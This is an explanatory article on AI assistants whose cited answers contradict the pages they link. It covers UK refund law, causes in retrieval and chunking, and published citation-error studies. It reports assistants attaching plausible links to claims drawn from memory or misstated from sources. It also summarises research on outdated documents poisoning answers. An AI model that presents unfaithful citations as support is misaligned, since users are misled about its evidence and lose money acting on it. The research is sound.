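# When an AI assistant's answer contradicts the source it cites: which should bind

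## What a cited answer is, and what it means for words to bind

An AI assistant answers users' questions in conversation, and some assistants also carry out tasks for the user or for the business that runs them. Many now search the web or a store of documents before they write a reply, then attach links to the pages they used. The reply is the answer, and each page that the assistant links or names as support is a cited source.

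Sometimes the two disagree. The link works and the page is real, but the claim in the answer is nowhere on the page, or the page has the opposite. A user who acts on the answer may lose money and then has to argue with someone about which text counts. Usually that someone is the deployer, meaning the business or public body that put the assistant in front of users. (The developer, which makes the underlying model or supplies the assistant, is often a different company.)

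Courts faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. For example, a salesman might promise something that contradicts the printed terms he is holding, or an official might misdescribe a regulation to a taxpayer. The law has many rules for such cases, and they do not all lead to the same result, partly because "which text binds?" combines several questions.

### How an assistant produces a cited answer

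Google breaks the process into five steps in its guide for programmers who connect its Gemini models to web search. Other developers' guides describe much the same process.

1. The user's question goes to the model, along with permission to use a search tool.
2. The model works out whether a search would improve the answer.
3. If so, it writes one or more search queries and runs them.
4. Results come back, and the model composes a reply from them. In the version that AWS's *Web search* describes (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business), each result is a title, a web address and a snippet of the page. Some models can also open a page and search within it, according to OpenAI's *Web search*.
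5. The user gets the text, with links tied to particular stretches of it.

Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: the system fetches documents first, and the model writes with them in view.

The model may receive much less of a cited page than a reader sees by clicking the link. A search snippet can state a rule and end just before the exception to it. OpenAI lets programmers choose how much search material the model gets before it writes, and notes that models often consult more pages than they cite. So a claim can come from a page the answer doesn't link to.

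Google's guide has a two-sentence sample answer about the Euro 2024 football final. A record attached to the answer links characters 0 to 56 (Spain's win over England) to an Al Jazeera page and characters 57 to 124 (Spain's fourth title) to a page from UEFA, the tournament's organiser. At this level, a link is only a pair of character positions and an address. None of the five steps compares the finished sentence with the page it cites.

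Anthropic's *Citations* describes a stricter arrangement. The software splits each document into sentences and returns every cited claim with the exact passage it cites and that passage's location. This makes checking much easier because the reader doesn't have to search a long page. But the model still words the claim itself, so a wrong claim could in principle appear beside an accurate quotation that contradicts it.

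Systems also differ in when they attach links. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that produce text and citations in a single pass from systems that draft the answer first and add or verify citations afterwards. With the draft-first method, a link may lead to a page that the system found after writing the sentence it supposedly supports. Users tend to assume that a link shows where the system got its information, which would be false in that case.

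A shop's assistant works the same way with fewer documents. *Policy and FAQs tool*, a page in the online-shop company Shopify's documentation for programmers, has a sample exchange in which a customer looking at discounted winter jackets asks about returns. The reply has an "answer" field containing a few sentences of prose and a "sources" field listing the shop's refund policy and an entry from its FAQ. Shopify has since moved such questions to a successor tool, named in its *Migrate from Storefront MCP*, but the example still illustrates the problem, because nothing in the two-field format forces the answer to agree with the sources.

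### The coat example

Suppose a customer in the UK is about to buy a £240 coat from a shop's website. She asks the shop's AI assistant how long she would have to return it. The assistant answers 60 days and links to the shop's returns page, where the limit is 30 days. She does not open the link. She buys the coat, changes her mind, and sends it back unworn 45 days after delivery. The shop refuses a refund and points to its returns page.

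The coat is not faulty, and UK law gives buyers strong rights over faulty goods but limited rights when they change their minds. Under *Accepting returns and giving refunds*, the UK government's guidance for sellers, a shop need not refund someone who bought an item in person and no longer wants it. Online buyers have 14 days from delivery to cancel and another 14 to send the item back, so our customer has until day 28 at the latest. After that, the seller decides whether to accept a return. Citizens Advice's *Changing your mind about something you've bought* notes that lots of shops accept unused goods for 14 or sometimes 30 days, although the law does not require it.

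So on day 45, any right she has to return the coat because she changed her mind must come from the shop's own statements, and the shop has made two different ones.

### Kinds of mismatch

The coat example is a contradiction because the answer states something that the cited source denies. An answer can also fail to match its source in milder ways.

| Kind of mismatch | Text of the linked page | Answer |
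|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Returns within 30 days | You have 60 days to return it |
| Unsupported claim | No mention of return postage | Return postage is free |
| Dropped qualifier | Sale items: 14 days, if unworn and with tags attached | You can return sale items within 14 days |
| Correct claim, wrong link | Delivery times only | You have 30 days to return it |

An unsupported claim often starts from a gap in the documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a clear example. A user asks how much the company Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but doesn't mention fundraising, and the model replies that the company raised no funds that month. The correct reply was that the documents did not contain the answer. For a lawyer, this differs importantly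 from the 60-day answer because the assistant's statement is the only one on the point. If the returns page doesn't mention postage, the shop cannot argue that the page gave customers the correct information.

People have long dropped qualifiers too. *SemanticCite* (2025) lists omitting critical qualifications among the common citation errors in scholarly writing, along with crediting findings to the wrong study. How much an omission matters depends on the reader. A customer whose sale jacket still has its tags loses nothing by reading the short version in the table, but for a customer who has cut the tags off, it is as wrong as a contradiction.

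For the coat buyer, the wrong link would be a clerical slip, since she would have the correct deadline, but she would lose the means to check it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved questions in biomedicine, separates two checks that are easy to confuse, whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim beside it. Answers that cited real papers that didn't support their claims were not detectably more or less likely to be well grounded otherwise, so a wrong link is poor evidence that the claim is wrong.

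These categories are hard to separate when counting citations. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts citations into five grades: fabricated (the claim is not in the source), misattributed, contradicted, amplified (the source makes the claim with less certainty or narrower scope) and supported. A true claim with the wrong link and an invented claim can both be graded "fabricated", because comparing one sentence with one page cannot distinguish them. The paper's finding that 30.6% of citations distort their sources counts only the fabricated and misattributed grades, so outright contradictions are additional.

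### Whose page it is

The coat buyer's dispute is relatively simple because the shop both published the returns page and put the assistant on its website. *Managing customer conversations*, a Shopify guide, tells merchants to edit their own product details, policies and pages to change the facts Shopify's customer-service agent uses. A deployer in this position can correct or remove either the page or the assistant, and the legal question is how to treat one party that has made two conflicting statements. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 British Columbia decision about a chatbot that misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares, is an example of this kind of dispute.

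Now suppose she had put the same question to a general-purpose assistant that has nothing to do with the shop. It answers "60 days" and links to the shop's returns page. The shop's only statement was 30 days, so it has a strong argument that it promised her nothing more. Any complaint she has is against the company that runs the assistant, which didn't sell her the coat and may not have charged her anything. When an assistant cites third parties' pages, its answers can also harm people who never used it, such as a man accused of fraud in an answer that cites a newspaper article clearing him.

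The remaining setting is the official text. Say the shop's assistant writes that UK law gives online buyers 60 days to cancel, and links to the government's guidance, which gives the period as 14 days. A shop cannot lengthen a statutory period by misdescribing it, but it can offer more than the law requires, as shops often do. Much therefore depends on the wording. "The law gives you 60 days" is a false statement about the law, while "we give you 60 days" is an offer. The linked page is also frequently not the law itself. The government's guidance is a plain-English summary, and the actual rules on a change of mind are in the Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013. An answer can match the guidance and still be wrong if the guidance has left something out.

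### Four senses of "bind"

People who ask whether a shop is "bound" by its assistant's answer are usually thinking of a refund. In this first sense, being bound means having to do what the words promised, so the shop must take the coat back on day 45 and return the £240.

A shop may instead have to pay for the loss that its words caused, which can be a different sum. In English law, damages for a careless false statement aim to put the claimant where she would have been without it. The sum therefore depends on what she would have done if the answer had been 30 days. If she would have posted the coat back on day 29, the false answer has cost her £240, less whatever the coat is still worth to her. If she can resell it for £100, her loss is £140. But suppose she went abroad before the coat arrived, first saw it when she came home on day 44, and would have bought it anyway. She could never have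 met the 30-day limit, so the false answer cost her nothing. On those facts, she gets the full £240 if the answer was a promise that the shop must keep, but no damages if it was only a careless misstatement.

A regulator or court can also order a business to stop making a false statement, or fine it for having made one, even if no particular customer can prove a loss. The UK's main consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate affected consumers. So even if a shop refunds the coat buyer as soon as she complains, it still hasn't dealt with the other customers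 who read "60 days" that month.

The CMA guidance also includes the reverse of the coat example, an agent that handles refund requests and does not always take account of the shop's extended returns policy. When the agent overlooks that policy, the page offers the customer more than the answer does, so the customer will want the page to bind. A rule that the answer always binds, adopted to protect customers, would work against the customer in this case.

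The last sense concerns the assistant rather than the deployer: which text should it follow when it notices the conflict? Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for programmers, suggests that the model look for a supporting quotation for each claim after drafting, and retract any claim for which it finds none. On that procedure the page wins, and "60 days" never reaches the customer. This seems plainly right for a draft that nobody has read yet. (It is not infallible. The shop may have moved to 60 days last week and forgotten to update the page, in which case the procedure deletes the true figure.)

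Following the source is much less clearly right once the assistant has already given its answer. Suppose the coat buyer returns to the chat on day 45 and asks for her refund. The assistant checks the returns page, finds 30 days, and turns her down. The assistant has followed its source, but if the shop is bound in the first sense, it has also given her a second wrong answer.

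## How an assistant comes to misstate the page it cites

A returns page usually holds more than one number. Suppose the page that the shop's assistant cites to the coat buyer reads:

> You can send back unworn items within 60 days of delivery for a full refund. We pay refunds to the card you used, usually within five working days. Coats and jackets, however, must reach us within 30 days of delivery.

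Her limit is 30 days, which is clear to anyone who reads all three sentences. The assistant can still answer 60 days, and the mistake can happen at any point from the search until the link appears.

### The search returns an outdated page

Say the shop added the sentence about coats in March, but the assistant searches a stored copy of the site from February. Its answer of 60 days is accurate for the old page, but the customer sees it with a link to the live page, which includes the coat exception. The answer contradicts the page it cites because the model was given an older version.

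A system that stores both the old and new versions of a page can still retrieve the wrong one. Many RAG systems turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", the two versions are almost equally close to a customer's question. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from software manuals, in which a question about version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, also retrieves passages about versions 14 and 16. Those passages give conflicting information about whether a certain function is still recommended.

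*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) measured how often a system gave outdated answers to questions about software whose details had changed. When the system had to answer, plain RAG gave the superseded value 15–40% of the time. When it could decline, the rate fell to 5–30%, partly because it declined so often. Deleting superseded values from the store before the search reduced the rate to 0–3%.

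An outdated document can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 real reversals of official positions, 70 of them changes to online platforms' policies. They first asked each question without a document, then took the questions a model got right and added a document containing the old answer. The document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model, both from families of models that anyone can download. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a newer model.

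Dates alone helped little. In a further test on 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, and the models mostly gave the same answers as before. But when the text included the old rule's end date, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. So adding "this policy applied until 1 March" to the shop's old page would probably help more than a date stamp.

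### The exception falls outside the passage

Now suppose the stored copy is up to date. Most systems don't search whole pages. They split each page into passages, which engineers call chunks, and hand the model only the passages that match best. The returns page could go through the process like this:

1. The software splits the page after its second sentence. The first passage contains the 60-day rule and the line about card refunds. The second contains the coat exception.
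2. The customer, who has the coat on her screen, asks "How long would I have to return this?" She doesn't type the word "coat".
3. The first passage matches her question better, and the search returns only that one.
4. The model writes "You have 60 days to return it for a full refund."
5. The software attaches the address of the page from which the passage came.

She sees a 60-day answer beside a link to a page that gives her 30. Checking the answer against the passage before it went out would not have caught the contradiction, because the passage supports the answer and only the full page contradicts it.

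Statutes are especially vulnerable to being split in the wrong place, because they often put a rule in one sentence and its exception in the next. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) gives an example from § 112 of the German Civil Code. A minor whose legal representative authorises them to run a business, with the family court's approval, can make any contract the business entails. The next sentence excludes transactions for which the representative would need the court's approval. One splitting method, which uses a language model to choose the boundaries, put the two sentences in different passages. A model that received only the first would overstate which contracts the minor can make.

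Prior and colleagues compared 21 search set-ups on 525 questions from laypeople. Splitting the code along its own subsections worked best, with the top ten results including 47% of the relevant sections on average. Cutting it into pieces of fixed length was among the worst methods, even though the pieces overlapped. They tested only the search, so the study doesn't show how many wrong answers each method would cause.

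### Memory overrides the passage

This time the model receives all three sentences. It also has a memory, which is whatever training left in its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. If the shop is big and allowed 60 days on everything for years, the old rule may have appeared many times in the training data. Here the model answers 60 days from memory, although the passage gives 30 for coats, and the customer gets a link to a page that the model had in full.

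Findings on how often models answer from memory when a document contradicts it used to look inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the documents used. The 2021 study replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, but the rest of the passage still fit the correct name. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer.

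The paper then reports new experiments on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a given film, each paired with a one-sentence document naming the wrong person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had answered from memory earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and to around 71% for the best-known subjects. Instructions had the largest effect. All five models in the study followed the document essentially every time when told to use nothing else, but the three commercial ones (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini) followed it only 6–12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

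This suggests that memory is a small risk for a shop whose assistant always has the page in view and has instructions to rely on it. I expect more trouble from an assistant that answers from memory and fetches the page only when the customer asks whether it is sure.

A returns policy, unlike the director of a film, can change, and according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a supplied text sways models least on facts that change or are in dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no similar pattern when looking at how often people edit a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but that sample consisted mostly of stable facts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models stick to memory more when they are confident in it, and that larger models do so more than smaller ones.

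### Facts from several pages run together

An answer can also go wrong when every passage retrieved is current and complete. Suppose the shop's loyalty scheme page reads "Members have an extra 30 days to return shoes." The search finds this page along with the returns page, and the model adds the two periods: "As a member, you have 60 days to return your coat." The link goes to the returns page. A customer who opens it finds the 30 days for coats but not the extra 30, and may reasonably assume that the rest is on another page.

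*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* records one such error, in which a model treated facts about two defendants as related and wrongly combined them. Merging sources can distort them even when they agree. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a checklist for grading such answers. It covers dropping a condition that the sources attach, turning a regional fact into a global one, reporting a drug's accelerated approval as full approval and, conversely, adding doubt to something the sources establish well.

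### The link comes after the claim

The draft-first systems that Saxena and colleagues describe write a sentence and then use it to search for a page to cite. The page they find is on the same subject but may not agree with the sentence, and the user sees an ordinary citation either way.

A model that writes text and citations in a single pass can do something similar. Researchers distinguish between *correct* and *faithful* citations. A citation is correct if the page supports the claim. It is faithful if the model also relied on the page when it produced the claim.

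*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with a question about the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. If the model took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If it answered from memory and then picked a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, though the user sees the same answer and citation. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. In a sloppier version, the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation isn't correct either.

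A correct but unfaithful citation does the coat buyer no harm, since the answer and the page both give 30 days. But they agree only by coincidence. If the assistant had remembered 60 days instead, it could have attached the same link by the same process. A page can also cause an answer that it doesn't support. When the splitting software cut off the coat exception, the assistant got its 60-day answer from the first sentence of the returns page, but the page as a whole contradicts that answer.

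Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but that figure measures how often a planted phrase led the model to cite a passage, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, on questions that real users had typed into a search engine. They took short phrases, usually just a name, from its cited answers and added them to the end of other passages, where they were not evidence for the answer. Then they asked the questions again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else, and 12% when it was chosen at random.

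### Tracing claims to their origin

Three studies from 2026 come closer to ordinary use. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it each simple question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

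With a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", the activity at the word "Uganda" strongly affected the citation. Copying it from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both. The model had apparently marked the name as one that also appeared in the document. The activity at the answer itself ("Kampala") mattered less than it should have if the model cited a document because it had used it. van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering and is based on matching names. They didn't map how the model forms its answers, so this remains a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from one model that mostly saw one document at a time. If it holds more widely, an assistant would link to the returns page because the page and the question are both about returning coats, regardless of the number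 in the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often cited claims come from the model's memory. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. An answer with the false number must have come from the passages, and one with the original number counts as coming from memory. In one case the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model wrote 1037, the true date, and cited two of the passages.

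They ran this on six open models, with these results on their main set of questions:

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Claims from memory | Of those, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

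The four larger models attached citations to claims from memory about as readily as to claims from the passages. The editing had removed the original number from every passage, so each citation for a claim from memory pointed to a text that did not contain the number in the answer, as in the coat example. Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these cases.

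The percentages depend on how wrong the planted number is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the planted date was two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good behaviour. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the planted number and then the one from memory, with a note that the source looked wrong. This is better still, since a shop's assistant that did the same would at least alert the customer to the conflict.

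Commercial products are harder to study because outsiders can't edit what the search returns. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also gave 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies. They split the answers into single claims and used a language model to look for a page that supported each one.

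The citation beside a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Some of the remaining claims matched a different citation in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% matched only pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. ChatGPT's searches returned about 28 addresses per answer, of which the answer cited about four. At least 15–20% of claims matched nothing and may have come from memory. These were the least accurate, averaging 2.84 out of 5 on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

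These figures measure whether the cited page supports a claim, so they can't establish whether the assistant took the claim from that page. The assistant may have produced a matching claim from memory, or taken a claim that no longer matches from a page that changed before the researchers checked it.

### Customer-service assistants

None of the three 2026 studies tested a shop's or an airline's assistant, so their percentages don't apply to such assistants. Memory may well interfere less in these assistants, because few models will have memorised a small shop's returns policy. In Abbas and colleagues' data, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 13.2% of cases where it could produce the number without any passages, but in only 2.9% of cases where it couldn't. Outdated copies may be a bigger problem, since shops change their policies far more often than historians revise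 dates. The deployer's instructions to the model matter too, and they are rarely public.

A deployer could run the number-swapping test on its own system by changing 30 days to 37 in a test copy of the returns page and asking the assistant about coats. A customer can't run that test, and sees the same "60 days" and the same working link whether the cause was an old copy, a bad cut, memory, a merger of two pages or a late link. The shop or its developer may be able to identify the cause, but only if one of them kept a record of the passages the model received.

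## How often cited answers misstate their sources

Published error rates for cited answers run from 11% to over 60%, because the assistants differ and because researchers count different things as errors. Some count dead links, some count pages that don't mention the claim, and some count pages that contradict it. The coat example, with 60 days in the answer and 30 on the page, is a contradiction. Contradictions are much rarer than pages that don't mention the claim. Three 2026 studies that count contradictions separately found rates of roughly 1–7% when the assistant can search.

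### The largest count

Seo and colleagues took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from law to cooking. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put the 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages and had another model, GPT-4o mini, compare each page with the sentence or two that cited it. Their dataset, CITETRACE, has 761,495 graded citations.

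| Grade | What the judge found | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes it with less certainty or narrower scope | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but in another context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

Adding the amplified and contradicted grades to the headline 30.6% (the bottom two rows) gives 38.8%.

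The judge's instructions suggest that more than 1.1% of citations have the coat buyer's problem. Under those instructions, a sentence is "amplified" if it stretches a narrow finding into a broad one or adds a specific number that materially changes the meaning of the page. An assistant that applies a general 60-day rule to a coat has done something similar, so the judge could have put the coat answer either in that grade or in the one that covers 1.1% of citations. Together the two grades cover 8.2% of citations.

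The "fabricated" label also covers some claims that are true or can be derived from the cited source. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Seo and colleagues present this as a fabrication because a keyword search of the page didn't find the figure. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply a survival rate of about 99.4%. Another "fabricated" claim, about the structure of an image-recognition model, was true but wasn't in the linked tutorial.

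The researchers could retrieve the pages behind only 63.2% of citations. They call their error rates lower bounds because the missing pages were disproportionately forums and social media. That reasoning makes sense for their separate measure of source quality, but it gives no reason to think assistants misstate forum threads more often than other pages.

The share fabricated or misattributed ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers extracted the claims. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which can include a sentence the link wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic, they list a field called "cited_text", and in Anthropic's own interface the field with that name holds text from the cited page, not from the answer. If the judge received that field, it was comparing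 text from each page with the page itself, and Anthropic's error rates are too low. One of the paper's Claude Haiku examples repeats its page almost word for word, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### From bad citations to bad answers

The more citations an answer has, the more likely it is that at least one misstates its source. *Verified Misguidance* tested ten models and found that the share of answers with at least one misleading citation ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for a version of Grok 4.1. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the top figure as a share of users, and the body gives "up to 90%" instead without explaining the difference.

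Both figures also include failures other than misstatements. An answer is counted if any of its citations fails any of three tests, one of which is whether the source is a suitable type for the subject. For example, Claude Haiku accurately reported what a fitness app's blog said, but the citation failed because the question was medical. On the test of whether the answer matches the cited page, the share of answers with at least one failure ranged from 35.6% to 91.8%.

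A simple calculation gives a similar impression. The dataset has 761,495 checkable citations across 112,000 answers, or 6.8 per answer. If each citation had a 30.6% chance of failing, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one failure would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.306)^{6.8} \approx 0.92$$

But 25,212 of those answers had no checkable citation at all. Without them, the average rises to 8.8 per answer and the formula gives 96%. (The match with the abstract's 96% is a coincidence.)

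The measured share is much lower. Weighting the ten models' results by their number of answers gives about 75%. The formula also overshoots for individual models:

| Model | Checkable citations per answer | Citations that fail | Answers with a failure, if independent | Answers with a failure, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 83% | 63% |
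| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 96% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 9.0 | 42.6% | 99% | 92% |

Failures probably cluster. A model that answers from memory and adds links afterwards may get most of an answer's citations wrong, while an answer drawn closely from good pages may have none wrong. The number of citations also varies. An answer with one citation has only one chance to fail, and answers with 20 don't offset this, because an answer with five failures still counts only once.

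The judge found 8,269 contradicted citations in 86,788 answers with checkable citations. If each were in a different answer, 9.5% of those answers would contain one. This is the maximum, whether or not contradictions occur independently of one another.

### Working links and unsupported facts

A working link is weak evidence that the claim beside it is right. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report with links. They checked whether each link opened, matched the subject of the claim, and supported its facts. For 12 of the 14 models, over 94% of links opened. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 80% of pages were on the right subject, but the share that supported the facts ranged from 39% (GPT-5 mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5).

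Five models appear in both this study and CITETRACE, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Seo and colleagues: fabricated or misattributed | Onweller and colleagues: facts not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 61.1% |

Claude Haiku has the lowest rate in both columns and GPT-5 mini the highest, so the broad ranking may be real, but the rates themselves clearly depend on the method. Onweller and colleagues fail a claim if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain. Their software also treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link. A background sentence can therefore count as a failure even if the model added the link only to support a later sentence.

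The judge that checked facts may not have received the whole page. The judge that assessed subject matter received only the first 5,000 characters, about two pages of print, and the paper doesn't state whether the fact-checking judge had the same limit. If it did, it would have failed any claim whose evidence came further down the page, and the true rates of support would be higher than reported.

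The study's most striking result concerns the number of searches. The researchers capped two models at between 2 and 150 uses of their search tools and measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, because a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but longer searches may also produce longer passages between links, so the software would assign more sentences to each link. They don't report how many citations each percentage is based on. The main comparison may also be small, because the paper describes 130 questions, but success rates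 such as 83.3% and 16.7% are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

Dead links are a separate problem and easier to solve. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten older systems gave in their answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, 3–13% of all links were invented. The worst system, Google's deep research agent, gave 113 links per task.

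Giving models a link checker nearly eliminated dead links. On a separate set of expert questions, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker would have passed the coat answer, because the shop's returns page opens normally.

### Two very different figures for Google

Two 2026 studies tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. One found that 11% of the content was unsupported, and the other found about 43%.

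Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and used a Grok model to check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0% and contradicted 2.7%. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other. In one contradiction, the overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

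Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used 3,611 health questions in September to test whether cited sources supported AI answers. With an automated judge, they found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements the judge could check, or 56.7% after correcting for its strictness. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

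Agnoli and colleagues suggest that harder questions and a different judge explain the gap. Difficulty probably explains little of it, because support in their data fell only from 52.2% on the simplest questions to 46.3% on the most complex. The amount of text graded at once may matter more. Xu and colleagues graded single facts, and gave credit if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported them. A longer statement can fail because of one unsupported detail. If 89% of single facts had support and failures were independent, a statement with three facts would pass only about 70% of the time.

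An unsupported statement can still be true. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against checklists written by physicians, and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and the share of its statements that its sources supported. The 43% is therefore not a measure of how often the medical advice is wrong. An unsupported statement about a shop's returns policy is more likely to be wrong, because the shop's page usually is the policy.

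### How often the page says the opposite

Most studies put contradicted and unsupported claims in one category. Here are the three that separate them:

| Study | What the judge compared | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | The citing sentences with the linked page | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single facts with all the pages an overview cites | 2.7% |
| *MagTrace* | Claims about magnetic materials with cited papers' abstracts | 5–7% with search, 17% without |

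*MagTrace* (2026) tests whether AI systems can find materials' magnetic properties in the scientific literature. The 17% represents 21 contradictions among 122 citations from a model that cited papers from memory. Even with search, the rate was well above those in the other two studies. This may be partly because a material has one magnetic order or another, so a wrong answer usually conflicts with the paper instead of merely going beyond it. Similarly, if a page gives a returns period for coats, any other figure contradicts it.

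Small rates also add up over a long answer. The 2.7% in Xu and colleagues' study amounts to 2,609 contradicted facts across 7,491 overviews, or about one for every three overviews.

### What some well-known figures count

News coverage still often mentions three 2025 studies, but none of their headline numbers measures how often a cited page fails to support the claim it is cited for.

- The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. This was a test of finding a known article, not of summarising one.
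- The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters review about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, a category that covers inaccuracy, missing context and opinion presented as fact, as well as poor sourcing. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%.
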